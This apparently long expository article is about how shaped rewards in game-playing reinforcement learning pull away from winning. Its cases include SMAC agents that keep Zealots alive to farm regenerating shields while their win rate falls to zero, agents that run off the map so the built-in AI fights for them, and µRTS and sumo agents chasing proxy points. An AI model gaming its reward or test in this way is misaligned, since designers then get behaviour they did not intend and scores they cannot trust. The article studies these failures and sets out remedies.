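A time penalty like the one Pang and colleagues used makes waiting less attractive. If every step subtracts d points, the undiscounted condition becomes w > (c − d) · n, so once d is larger than c, winning now scores higher even without a bonus. But the penalty can also make losing quickly attractive. If each further step has a net reward of −1 and 5,000 steps remain, an agent with no prospect of winning scores higher by losing at once, unless the penalty for losing is over 5,000 points larger than the penalty for reaching the time limit.

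## StarCraft II combat tasks: return rises while wins fall

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) reduces StarCraft II to short battles, with no mining or base building. Unlike the Blizzard score, the usual SMAC reward includes a large bonus for winning. Agents have still learned to give up wins for more reward, and in one case researchers plotted return and win rate as this happened.

### Small battles with one agent per unit

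*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents a common test for teams of agents that must cooperate. A separate agent controls each unit on the team and observes only what lies within a fixed distance of that unit. The game's built-in program controls the enemy army. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat.

The stated goal is the highest possible win rate. At intervals during training, the designers switched off random exploration and had the team play 32 test battles. They included battles that timed out in the count. If they had left these out, a team that stayed alive but never finished off the enemy would have had no defeats on its record.

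On the map 3s_vs_5z, three Stalkers face five Zealots. Stalkers shoot from a distance, while Zealots have to get close to attack but are much stronger at that range. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, the Stalkers can win only by kiting, which means running so that the Zealots give chase, turning to shoot, and repeating this until they have killed the Zealots one by one. This takes 100 time steps or more, and the battle stops after 250.

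### A reward scaled to 20

By default, SMAC uses a shaped reward that gives agents points for damaging enemy units, killing them and winning. It also offers an outcome reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a defeat, but the designers encourage everyone to use the shaped reward so that results are comparable. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Shapley Machine*, 2025) give the usual values as 1 point per point of damage, 10 per kill and 200 for a win. The environment then rescales the total so that the intended maximum on every map is 20.

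*SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lightweight imitation of SMAC, spells out the scaling:

scaled return = 20 × (damage + 10 × kills + 200 for a win) ÷ (enemy health and shields + 10 × number of enemies + 200)

A Zealot has 100 points of health and 50 points of shield, so on 3s_vs_5z the intended total comes to exactly 1,000:

| What the team does | Points | Scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the health and shields of five Zealots | 750 | 15 |
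| Kills five Zealots | 50 | 1 |
| Wins the battle | 200 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 |

Three quarters of the reward is for damage, which seems harmless because a team wins exactly when it has dealt all the damage available.

### How the same shield pays again

The flaw comes from Protoss shields, which absorb damage before the unit loses health and grow back if the unit is not hit for a while. Protoss health does not grow back. A Zealot therefore has 150 points to lose at first and up to 50 more each time its shield refills. If the reward counts the removal of those points but subtracts nothing when they return, the team can shoot the shield away and then run until it has refilled. The team can repeat this for as long as the Zealot is alive, and each round adds 50 points, or 1 on the scaled return.

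Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work on SMAC, described this behaviour to Dharna and colleagues. When the agents could have killed Protoss units, they repeatedly let the units' shields recover and then attacked again. His account is firsthand, but it doesn't include the map or any win rates.

Suppose the team has killed four Zealots and shot away the shield and nearly all the health of the last one. Killing it would earn 10 points for the kill and 200 for the win. Sparing it until time runs out forgoes those 210 points, which 210 ÷ 50 = 4.2 refilled shields would repay. Keeping more Zealots alive makes the trade easier, because they share the cost of a single lost win bonus:

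| Zealots alive at the time limit | Bonuses given up | Refills needed per Zealot, health nearly gone | Refills needed per Zealot, health untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 220 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 230 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 250 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

With one Zealot left, its shield would have to refill fully at least every 60 steps or so to make the trade worthwhile within 250 steps, and in practice faster, since killing the other four takes time. With all five alive and nearly dead, one refill each is enough to break even. The agent would therefore probably get the highest return by wearing down several Zealots and rotating among them, so that some shields recover while the Stalkers shoot at others.

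Discounting somewhat increases the damage a team must do each step to gain by delaying a win. Samvelyan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so delaying a reward of 210 points by one step reduces its value by about 2.1 points. A team facing one nearly dead Zealot therefore gains by waiting only if it can shoot away more than 2.1 regrown shield points per step. With five such Zealots, the threshold is 2.5 points per step in total, or 0.5 per Zealot. As in the fighting games, though, discounting also reduces the value of a distant win. From 250 steps away, the 200-point bonus is worth about 16 points, less than a third of the points for shooting away one full shield.

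### MA-Trace learns to win, then stops

Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced MA-Trace, a policy gradient method that collects experience from many battles in parallel. They tested it on SMAC's 14 maps with the shaped reward and a discount factor of 0.99. They ran training ten times on each map, stopping each run after three days (usually about 300 million steps) or when results stopped changing.

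In one run on 3s_vs_5z, the team won almost every battle after a short period of training. Later, the mean return began to climb quickly while the win rate fell and became unstable. The decline was not limited to that run. By the end of training, the median win rate over the ten runs was 0%, as were the upper and lower quartiles.

Zawalski and colleagues cautiously conclude that the agents had learned to keep the Zealots alive and earn reward by repeatedly damaging their shields as they regenerated. The way the reward is calculated makes other explanations unlikely. A team that wins has removed every point of health and shield and collected every bonus, so it has earned at least 20. Once a team wins almost every battle, its average return can rise quickly only if it removes shield points that have grown back. If the training had simply broken down, the return should have fallen along with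 the wins.

MA-Trace nearly mastered this map before switching to behavior that earned a higher return, so its final scores alone would wrongly suggest that it cannot handle the map. Anyone who saved copies of the agents during training would have had to keep the one with the highest win rate to get a team that wins, since the one with the highest return farms reward instead.

The enemy has shields on six of the 14 maps, and MA-Trace lost its way on only one of them. The table gives median win rates alongside those of MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams:

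| Team | Enemy | MA-Trace | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 99% | 100% |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 97% | 100% |
| 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 100% | 100% |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | 87% | 84% |
| 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots | 85% | 88% |
| 3 Stalkers | 5 Zealots | 0% | 100% |

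Enemy shields that refill are not enough to create the loophole, because the team also has to survive while they refill. On 3s_vs_5z it can do this by staying out of reach, a skill it also needs to win. Waiting is dangerous on four of the other maps because the enemy has units that shoot back. Range doesn't fully explain the difference between maps, since the Hydralisks also shoot from a distance at Zealots that can't, though eight Zealots may be harder to outrun than five. As in CoastRunners, the loophole depends on the layout of the task as well as on the reward.

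It is less clear why MAPPO did not learn to farm too. QMIX, which learns the value of the team's actions, won 98% of its battles on this map. One possible reason is that some teams with perfect win rates did not train for long enough to discover farming. Wang and colleagues, for instance, trained their SMAC agents for 20 million steps, about a fifteenth of what MA-Trace completed in three days. Testing this explanation would require training those teams for longer on the same reward, which the comparison in the table doesn't do.

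### From late wins to no wins

A team gets the highest return by farming for as long as possible and killing the Zealots just before time runs out. A team that does this perfectly still wins every battle, so its win rate doesn't show that it was farming.

But the team is now finishing close to a limit at which a win becomes a defeat, so a missed shot or a Zealot that takes a different path can lose the game. The reward also encourages the team to delay the win. With one Zealot left, another refill is worth 1 scaled point, and the win and last kill together are worth 4.2, so allowing another refill raises the expected return unless it lowers the chance of winning by more than about 24 percentage points. A small change in timing can therefore change the win rate a lot and the return very little, which may be why the win rate on 3s_vs_5z became unstable.

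MA-Trace's standard agents also can't tell step 100 of a battle from step 240, except by indirect signs such as how much health the Zealots have left. The observations that Samvelyan and colleagues list for each unit include distances, health, shields and terrain, but not the time elapsed, and the standard MA-Trace network has no memory of earlier steps. If farming is the better choice in a given situation early in the battle, the agent will therefore tend to farm in that situation late in the battle too.

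A simplified example shows where this leads. Suppose the team has one nearly dead Zealot left and has earned 15.8 points. It can kill the Zealot for another 4.2, or let the shield refill, shoot it away for 1 point, and face the same choice again. There is time for ten refills, and because the team has no clock, it kills with the same probability at each opportunity. Without discounting, the results are:

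| Chance of killing at each opportunity | Win rate | Average scaled return |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 20.0 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 21.0 |
| 20% | 89% | 23.1 |
| 10% | 65% | 24.4 |
| 5% | 40% | 25.1 |
| 0% | 0% | 25.8 |

The return rises with each row of the table. Moving from the first row to the second loses one win in a thousand battles, while moving to the last row from the one before it loses 40 in a hundred and adds only 0.7 points of return. A training method that follows the return would at first seem to improve the team without reducing its wins, and then the win rate would fall. One Zealot probably can't provide ten refills in 250 steps, but several Zealots together might. If there is time for only six refills, the team with the highest return wins just under half of its battles, so farming does not necessarily reduce the win rate to zero.

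### What a return above 20 means

Since the designers scaled the reward to a maximum of 20, a return above 20 shows that the team has been rewarded more than once for some of the enemy's health or shields. Wang and colleagues describe 20 as the highest achievable return, but *SMAClite* notes that the total can exceed 20 when health or shields regenerate. Units can regain health as well as shields, because some heal slowly all the time and others can heal their allies. On one SMAC map the enemy has a Medivac, a flying medic, and a team could in principle spare it so that it keeps healing the others.

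A return slightly above 20 is normal on 3s_vs_5z, because kiting takes a long time and shields sometimes grow back while the Stalkers are running, even when the team is trying to win. A return that keeps rising after the win rate has levelled off is more suspicious. If the agents in the MA-Trace run went through a stage of farming first and winning late, this pattern would have been visible before the wins collapsed.

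A team can farm and still have a return below 20. One that spares the last Zealot in every battle and gets three refills from it earns 15.8 + 3 = 18.8 without ever winning. That is also the average return of a team that wins 94% of its battles with no refills and earns nothing in the rest. A more direct check is to divide the damage dealt in a battle by the enemy's starting health and shields. A result above 1 means the team removed some points that had grown back, whether or not it won.

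### Whether agents can still farm shields

Dharna and colleagues write that the SMAC designers patched the exploit, but they give no date. They place the patch before the discovery of a second exploit, which Jakob Foerster, another of the designers, remembers from the first experiments without reward shaping. That order suggests an early fix, perhaps before the public release in 2019. But agents trained with MA-Trace were farming shields in 2021, so either the fix came later than that order suggests or it did not fully remove the exploit.

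Zawalski and colleagues say they used version 4.10 of SMAC, but 4.10 is a StarCraft II release number, so it identifies the game they ran and not the code that calculated the reward. WhiRL, the research group behind the benchmark, warns on its *SMAC* code page that performance is not always comparable between versions of StarCraft II and that users should not compare new results with those from the original paper.

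Later papers keep the same bonuses but describe the reward for damage in ways that differ on whether farming would work. *SMAClite* counts the health and shield points removed at each step, which allows farming. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula that adds up reductions in enemy health and doesn't mention shields. Taken literally, the formula gives no reward for shield damage. If "health" is meant to include shields, a refill counts as a negative reduction and cancels the reward for the next round of damage. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) subtracts the enemy's remaining health, so a refill would lower the reward if health includes shields. These are probably loose summaries of one standard reward, but they don't establish whether it allows farming. SMACv2, a successor from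 2023, also includes Protoss armies, so whether it can be farmed depends on the same detail.

One fix is to subtract points whenever a shield grows back, so that a full round of farming adds up to zero, as it would under potential-based shaping. Another is to cap the reward for damaging each enemy at the health and shields it started with. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* has a second setting that rewards only kills and victory. This would also remove the loop, since dead Zealots don't come back, but it would give agents less feedback early in training.

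Raising the win bonus is a weaker fix. In the example with ten refills, raising it from 200 points to more than 490 would make an immediate win worth more than never winning. But a team that can time its attack would still earn the most by winning late.

### Winning by leaving the battlefield

Agents trained on the outcome reward alone don't farm, because damage earns them nothing. Zawalski and colleagues consider this reward far too hard to learn from on most SMAC maps. The designers tried it anyway in the experiments that Foerster described to Dharna and colleagues. The rewards went up, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight.

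The designers looked at the battles and found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. StarCraft II's built-in program took over the team outside that area and fought fairly well. The designers then changed how the boundary worked so that the program could no longer take over.

Return and win rate presumably rose together with an outcome reward, so comparing them would not have revealed that another program was doing the fighting.

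## µRTS and drone racing: agents trained on shaped reward against agents trained to win

In the SMAC battles, return and win rate diverged as a single team trained. Two other experiments, one in the strategy game µRTS and one with racing drones, trained some agents on a shaped reward and others on a reward tied more closely to winning, then compared their results.

### Action guidance in µRTS

The µRTS shaped reward gave 7 points for each combat unit but only 5 for a win, while agents trained on the outcome reward alone had learned almost nothing. Huang and Ontañón developed action guidance to get the quick start of a shaped reward without its bias. The method trains two agents on the same games. An auxiliary agent learns from the shaped reward, while the main agent learns only from the outcome reward.

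In the version that worked best, the auxiliary agent chose 95% of the actions for the first 2 million time steps and the main agent chose the rest. The auxiliary agent soon learned to build and attack, so some of these games ended in wins. Over the next 7 million steps, its share of the actions fell steadily to zero.

Both agents learn from every game, whichever of them chose the actions. When the auxiliary agent chose an action, the main agent weights it by the probability that its own policy would have chosen it, divided by the probability under the auxiliary agent's policy. If those probabilities are 10% and 40% for an attack, the attack gets a weight of 0.25. Huang and Ontañón also limit how much any one ratio can change the policy. The shaped reward therefore affects which games the main agent learns from, but not how it scores them.

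In early tests, the main agent sometimes settled on a useless policy after too many games without reward. Huang and Ontañón therefore also tried skipping an agent's update when the agent received no reward in a batch of games.

They tested these methods on two tasks that matter here. In DefeatRandomEnemy, the agent plays a full match against the weak, mostly random opponent. In ProduceCombatUnits, the goal is to build as many combat units as possible. The table gives averages over ten seeds:

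| Training method | DefeatRandomEnemy: mean match outcome | ProduceCombatUnits: units built |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward only | −0.07 ± 0.03 | 0.00 ± 0.01 |
| Shaped reward | 0.08 ± 0.17 | 9.57 ± 0.30 |
| Guidance, long fade | 0.11 ± 0.35 | 8.31 ± 2.62 |
| Guidance, long fade, skipping | 0.52 ± 0.35 | 6.96 ± 4.04 |
| Guidance, short fade | −0.06 ± 0.04 | 2.95 ± 4.48 |
| Guidance, short fade, skipping | −0.05 ± 0.03 | 9.48 ± 0.51 |
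| Guidance, never below 50% | 0.40 ± 0.37 | 9.67 ± 0.17 |
| Guidance, never below 50%, skipping | 0.30 ± 0.42 | 9.36 ± 0.35 |

The match outcomes are wins minus losses, not win rates. An average of 0.52 is compatible with a win rate anywhere from 52%, if the agent drew all its other games, to 76%, if it drew none. The shaped agents' average of 0.08 is compatible with a win rate from 8% to 54%. Draws probably account for much of the gap between the two averages. In one recorded game, a shaped agent had workers, a barracks and an army but had not won after 6,000 steps of the game clock, while an agent trained with action guidance was about to win after 440.

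The difference between 0.52 and 0.08 is too large to be luck in training, if the ± figures are standard deviations between seeds, as they appear to be. But 0.52 is the best of six versions, picked after the results were known. The six average about 0.20, and both versions with a short fade did no better than the outcome reward alone. Skipping batches without reward improved the long-fade version's results on DefeatRandomEnemy and worsened them on ProduceCombatUnits, and Huang and Ontañón call the evidence for skipping inconclusive. The experiment shows only that a well-tuned version of action guidance can beat this shaped reward.

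### Where the shaped reward did well

On ProduceCombatUnits, the shaped reward matched the best versions of action guidance because it gave 7 points for each combat unit, which was the goal of the task, and 1 point each for buildings and for harvesting and returning resources, which were steps toward that goal. In DefeatRandomEnemy, the goal was to win, and the combat units that earned the same 7 points were only a means to it.

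Even so, the agents played differently in a way the unit counts don't show. Agents trained on the shaped reward gathered every resource on the map before building their first combat unit. In Huang and Ontañón's example, such an agent had three units after 1,410 steps of the game clock, while an agent trained with action guidance had three after 890. In a real match, the slower agent would have no army to meet an early attack.

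Action guidance can also teach the main agent to gather everything first. Agents with a long fade did this, having copied the auxiliary agent for longer. A short fade left the main agent freer to find a better order of play, but on the harder task the guidance ended before the agent had learned to win.

### Higher shaped return without more wins

Huang and Ontañón did not report shaped returns for DefeatRandomEnemy, so their results can't show whether the two measures rank agents in opposite orders. The evidence for a conflict comes from how the agents played. Some shaped agents rushed the enemy with workers, and others concentrated on gathering and building. Huang and Ontañón suggest this happened because the different styles earned similar shaped returns. The best version of action guidance almost always produced a rush. An agent that wins in 440 steps has little time to collect points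 for units and resources, so it very likely had the lower shaped return.

A follow-up paper, *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021), recorded both measures. The researchers trained agents against CoacAI, the winner of the 2020 µRTS competition, and changed the reward weights to 10 for a win, −10 for a loss and 4 for a combat unit. The difference between winning and losing was now worth five combat units, whereas a win had previously been worth less than one.

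The conflict between shaped return and winning remained. In most of the experiments, agents trained from different seeds had nearly the same shaped return, but their match results could differ drastically. Choosing a seed by shaped return would therefore have been a poor way to find an agent that won.

Huang and colleagues also compared agents that command their units one at a time with agents that command all of them at once. The agents that commanded all their units at once reached a much higher shaped return, but their match results were about the same. They built more barracks and combat units, and they harvested more efficiently, using three workers where other µRTS programs use fewer. These skills raised the shaped return but led to few extra wins against CoacAI, though they might have helped more against another opponent.

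Huang and colleagues chose not to raise the win bonus further, toward the kind of bound worked out for fighting games, because anecdotal evidence suggests that very large rewards can make training worse. They kept the shaped reward and selected the best of four seeds by match results. Their best agent won 91% of its games against a pool of 13 other programs, so training on a shaped reward can produce a strong player when the agent is selected by its wins.

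### Four ways to train a racing drone

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, asked whether drones race better when they learn from racing a rival. They trained small four-rotor drones in simulation to fly through a series of gates, using two kinds of reward, each with and without a rival:

| Scheme | What the reward pays for | Rival during training |
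|---|---|---|
| Dense, alone | Getting closer to the next gate | No |
| Dense, with rival | Getting closer to the next gate and gaining ground on the rival | Yes |
| Sparse, alone | Passing gates and completing laps | No |
| Sparse, with rival | Passing gates and completing laps, with more for being ahead | Yes |

The sparse reward arrives throughout the race, so it is not strictly an outcome reward. A drone earns 10 points for passing a gate in the lead and 5 for passing one behind the rival, plus 50 for completing a lap in the lead. It loses points for hard steering and up to 2 for a crash. Both tracks require six gate passes per lap, so a lap is worth 110 points in front and 30 behind.

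This reward follows winning much more closely than the µRTS weights do, but it can still favor a loser. Suppose a drone leads for two laps and crashes just after starting the third. It has earned 220 points and loses 2 for the crash, for a total of 218. Its rival earned 60 points over the same two laps, flies the last lap unopposed for 110, and wins the race with 170. (This leaves out the steering penalties.)

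### Lap times and races

Pasumarti and colleagues first tested the drones trained alone. Each flew 50 runs of three laps on a lemniscate track, which is shaped like a figure of eight, and on a more complex track, with and without obstacles:

| Track | Dense: average lap | Dense: runs finished | Sparse: average lap | Sparse: runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemniscate | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s | 100% |
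| Complex | 5.68 s | 98% | 6.42 s | 94% |
| Lemniscate, obstacles | No lap completed | 0% | 5.72 s | 98% |
| Complex, obstacles | No lap completed | 0% | 10.08 s | 0% |

On clear tracks, a drone training alone did better with the dense reward than with the sparse reward. Its laps were 10 to 12% shorter, and it finished at least as many runs. On tracks with obstacles, the drone trained with the dense reward failed completely.

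The dense reward at each step is the reduction in distance to the next gate. Pasumarti and colleagues explain that this discourages a drone from moving away from the gate, which it must do to get around an obstacle. But the drone regains the lost reward when it flies back toward the gate. A drone that starts 4 meters away, backs off to 6 and then reaches the gate earns −2 and then +6, for a total of 4, the same as if it had flown straight there. Without discounting, then, a drone that gets around the obstacle has a higher return than one that never reaches the gate. The reward ranks the finished flights correctly, but the better one is hard to find because every detour begins with negative rewards.

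In the main test, drones from each pair of training schemes raced head-to-head in simulation, 50 times on each version of each track. The first drone to complete three laps won, and the race was a draw if both crashed. The drones trained on the sparse reward with a rival won 91.17% of their races on average. On the clear tracks, they beat the drones trained alone on the dense reward in all 50 races on the lemniscate and in 42 of 50 on the complex track.

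The average somewhat overstates their performance, because in five of the twelve pairings the opponents came from schemes that obstacles kept from getting around the course. If the winning scheme won all of those races, its average over the other seven pairings was about 85%, which is still high.

The winning scheme's weakest results came on the lemniscate track, where it won 62% of races against drones trained alone on the sparse reward and 66% against drones trained on the dense reward with a rival. Neither opponent was especially good. The drones trained alone on the sparse reward had slower laps than those trained alone on the dense reward, which the winning scheme had beaten in all 50 races. According to Pasumarti and colleagues, the weaker opponents often flew into the other drone or behaved in ways it had not seen in training. A drone can therefore have a lower win rate against a clumsy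 opponent than against a faster, more orderly one.

The same thing happened with real drones, in matches of only three races each. On the lemniscate track, the scheme trained to win drew all three races with the dense scheme trained with a rival, which flew poorly and lost to every other scheme. The scheme trained to win crashed in two of those races while clearly ahead. Its overall win rate on that track was no better than that of the dense scheme trained alone, though it won their direct match. On the complex track, it won two races against that scheme and drew the third.

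The gain came from combining the sparse reward with a rival. Without a rival, the sparse reward had little advantage over the dense one except around obstacles, and adding a rival to the dense reward often made the results worse. With a rival, a drone trained on the sparse reward earns more by being ahead, and it has to keep improving as the rival does. The trained drones also slowed down after their rival crashed, which a reward for progress would have given them no such reason to do. They averaged 5.9 meters per second against a working rival and 5.3 after a crash, when flying faster could only put the remaining points at risk.

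### Fading out the shaped reward

Annealing is a simpler way to combine the two kinds of reward. The designer trains one agent, starting with a shaped reward and gradually replacing it with the outcome reward, whereas action guidance uses separate agents for the two kinds of reward.

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, used it to train simulated bodies, some human-shaped and some four-legged, for contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. A body that can't stand up will not win a sumo match by accident, so the outcome reward alone taught these agents nothing. The reward at each step was

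reward = α × (shaped reward) + (1 − α) × (result of the match),

with the result paid only on the last step. The weight α started at 1 and fell in a straight line to 0. Agents typically trained with some shaped reward for only 10 to 15% of the training, and after that only the result counted.

To test whether fading out (annealing) the shaped reward mattered, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents on the full shaped reward plus the result throughout training. They then had the two groups play each other at intervals during training and averaged the results over 800 games each time. The agents trained with annealing won clearly in both sumo and penalty kicks.

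The agents trained without annealing had learned the behavior that the shaping rewarded. In sumo, they stood up and moved to the center of the ring, but did little else. Goalkeepers learned to stay on their feet without defending the goal. Kickers carried the ball toward the goal instead of kicking it, which a goalkeeper trained with annealing could easily stop.

The sumo weights help to explain this. A human-shaped agent received 5 points for every step it stayed upright, minus small penalties for effort and for distance from the center. It earned 1,000 points for a win and lost 1,000 for a loss or a draw. That 2,000-point gap equals the reward for standing for 400 steps. Bansal and colleagues also used a discount factor of 0.995, which reduces the gap to about 730 points when the end of the match is 200 steps away. Standing for those 200 steps is worth about 630. An agent that risks a fall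 to attack could therefore lose a good deal of reward, and a successful attack ends the match and the reward for standing.

Annealing makes the training curve almost useless as a measure of progress. Suppose an agent stands for 300 steps in each match and wins half its matches. At the start of training, it collects 5 points per step, or 1,500 per match. Once α reaches 0, the same play earns an average of 0 because wins and losses cancel, even though the agent's win rate hasn't changed. Designers who use annealing need to track win rate separately, against fixed opponents.

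Later projects took up the idea. *CompetEvo* (2024) uses nearly the same formula for fights between simulated bodies. *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) describes RAISocketAI, which in 2023 became the first deep reinforcement learning agent to win the µRTS competition, winning 72% of its games. Its training began mainly on rewards for units and resources and ended on wins and losses alone. But Goodfriend did not train a version without annealing, and also changed the network, the opponents and the maps, so the win is weak evidence that annealing itself helped.

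Goodfriend later trained a new agent without any shaped reward. It first learned to imitate Mayari, a hand-written program that had won the 2021 competition. Imitation replaced the shaped reward as the way to get the agent to a level where it sometimes won. The agent then trained on wins and losses, and it won 88% of its benchmark games, the same share as RAISocketAI.

On the largest map, where the agent's games averaged about 3,500 steps, this method failed. After imitation, the agent beat CoacAI in 20% of games and Mayari in 40%. After further training on wins and losses, those rates fell to 0% and 5%. So an agent that already wins some games can still get worse under an outcome reward when games are long, although the outcome reward was enough in the shorter games of Generals.io.

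### Why experts choose poor weights

If annealing and action guidance are remedies for badly chosen weights, why don't designers choose better ones? In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people choose weights. All had research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning, and 17 were PhD students. Each had an hour to train an agent for a very small game and could earn a bonus if the agent did well.

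The game takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants assigned a reward to each of four conditions: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. They could have given 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and an agent trained with the available methods would have learned from that reward.

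All but one of the 30 shaped the reward anyway, and 53% ended up with a reward that failed to encode the task. For at least some positions of the food and water, an agent that maximized such a reward would not have maximized its time without hunger. This standard is strict, since a reward had to work for every position to pass. When the food and water were in neighboring corners, 83% of the rewards worked, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners, so many designers had written a reward that worked only in the easier case.

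Booth and colleagues trace the errors mainly to a habit of judging each condition separately. Most participants (83%) reasoned about which condition was best or worst and assigned points in that order. Only 30% mentioned that an agent adds up its rewards over time.

One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. These rewards rank the four states sensibly, but the best policy under them is to stay at the water and drink forever. Suppose the food is nine steps away, as it can be on the smaller of the two grids in the study. A successful trip earns about 3 points on the way there, 9 while the agent eats, and −9 on the way back once it is thirsty, which comes to about 0.1 per step. On more than half of its trips, the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food and does worse. An agent that stays at the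 water never eats, but it has a higher return, averaging at least 0.17 per step.

The µRTS weights look like the same mistake. An agent earns 7 points for each combat unit it builds and can build many in a game, but it can win only once. The 7 points seem reasonable next to the 1 point for a worker, since a combat unit is worth more. Huang and colleagues say they picked the weights in their later version by hand, with very little tuning.

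More tuning might not have helped. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the food-and-water game, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. They ranked the rewards by how well the agents avoided hunger, and the two rankings had almost nothing in common. A designer who adjusts weights until an agent performs well may therefore end up with weights that suit one training setup but not another. The study covers only one game, though, and designers of most real games have more than an hour.

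### Checking a reward before training

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, tested a way to catch bad weights early, using a version of the same game. A person ranks a small set of recorded games from best to worst, and a program ranks them again by return. If there are no ties, the score is

score = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked in opposite ways) ÷ all pairs.

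A score of 1 means that ranking the games by return puts every pair in the same order as the person did, and −1 means that it reverses every pair. Four games make six pairs, so with one pair reversed the score is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

In the study, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards. When they saw only the weights, they picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When they also saw the scores, they picked it 93% of the time. The group was small, and its members chose between finished rewards, which is easier than writing their own.

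Someone designing a reward for a competitive game can try this with little effort, because wins and losses already show which games were better. But a perfect score on single games is not enough. FightLadder's reward always ranks the winner of a round above the loser, yet it can give a higher average return to the fighter that wins less often. Muslimani and colleagues let a person rank mixtures of runs as well as single ones. For example, the person could compare a mixture of nine safe drives and one crash with a car that stays parked. For a fighting game, the designer would compare one fighter's whole record with another's.

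## Generals.io: shaping that leaves the best strategy unchanged

Comparing a reward with a person's ranking can expose bad weights before training. A designer can also rule out one kind of conflict in advance by using potential-based shaping, which makes the intermediate rewards cancel over every game. It gives each position a score and rewards the agent according to changes in that score, so by the end of the game the agent has lost any reward it gained from getting ahead. Researchers have trained strong agents for Generals.io, an online strategy game, both with and without this shaping.

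### Land, armies and generals

Two players share a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Each starts with a single cell, the general, and wins by capturing the opponent's general. A general produces one army unit every second turn, and each ordinary cell a player owns produces one every 50 turns. Players send units into neighboring cells to take land. When two armies meet, they cancel one for one, and the larger army keeps the cell. The map also contains neutral castles, which produce units as fast as a general but take 40 to 50 units to capture.

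Fog hides everything more than one cell away from a player's own land, but a public scoreboard shows each player's total land and units. A designer could turn those totals into a reward, since more land means a bigger army later. If the reward were one point for each captured cell, with nothing deducted for a lost one, two agents could earn points all game by trading the same border cell back and forth, much as the SMAC agents farmed shields.

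### Why the payments cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add intermediate rewards without this danger. The designer chooses a potential, written Φ, which assigns a number to every state of the game. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the usual reward,

payment = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng and colleagues proved that the best policies with these added rewards are the same as the best policies without them. They also proved that a reward added in any other form can change the best policy in some environment. Other shaped rewards may still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular game, but the designer has to know something about the game to be sure.

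The core of the proof is short. Take γ = 1 and a game that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The payments add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain. Mathematicians call this telescoping. Discounting multiplies the payment at step t by γᵗ, and the same terms still cancel, which is why the formula has a γ in front of Φ(s′). The discounted total is

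γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The agent has no influence over the starting state. If the final state has a potential of zero, the payments therefore add up to −Φ(s₀) in every game, whether the agent wins or loses and however long it takes. Here is a game with γ = 1 in which the lead changes hands:

| Moment | Potential | Payments since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Start, players level | 0 | – |
| Agent slightly ahead | 0.20 | +0.20 |
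| Agent behind after a failed attack | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Agent well ahead | 0.45 | +0.55 |
| Game over | 0 | −0.45 |
| Total | | 0 |

A loop therefore earns nothing when γ = 1, but it can earn reward when γ is below 1. If the potential is −1 and γ is 0.99, a six-step loop earns about 0.06. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that even individual steps around a loop can earn positive reward. The agent still gains nothing from the loop over the whole game. In this example, the loop delays the final shaping reward by six steps, and discounting reduces that reward by the same 0.06.

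Randløv and Alstrøm described the classic failure of reward shaping in 1998. Their agent received reward for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly. If the reward had been based on a potential, the agent would have lost as much reward riding away from the goal as it gained riding toward it.

### What the last state must be worth

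Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that an agent can learn the wrong strategy if the final state has a nonzero potential. In his example, an agent chooses between two exits. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a potential of zero with γ = 1, the agent gets a shaped return of 1,000 from the first exit and 110 from the second, so it learns to take the first even though the second has the higher reward. The final potential can change which strategy is best because the agent's actions determine where the game ends, whereas no action affects the starting potential Φ(s₀).

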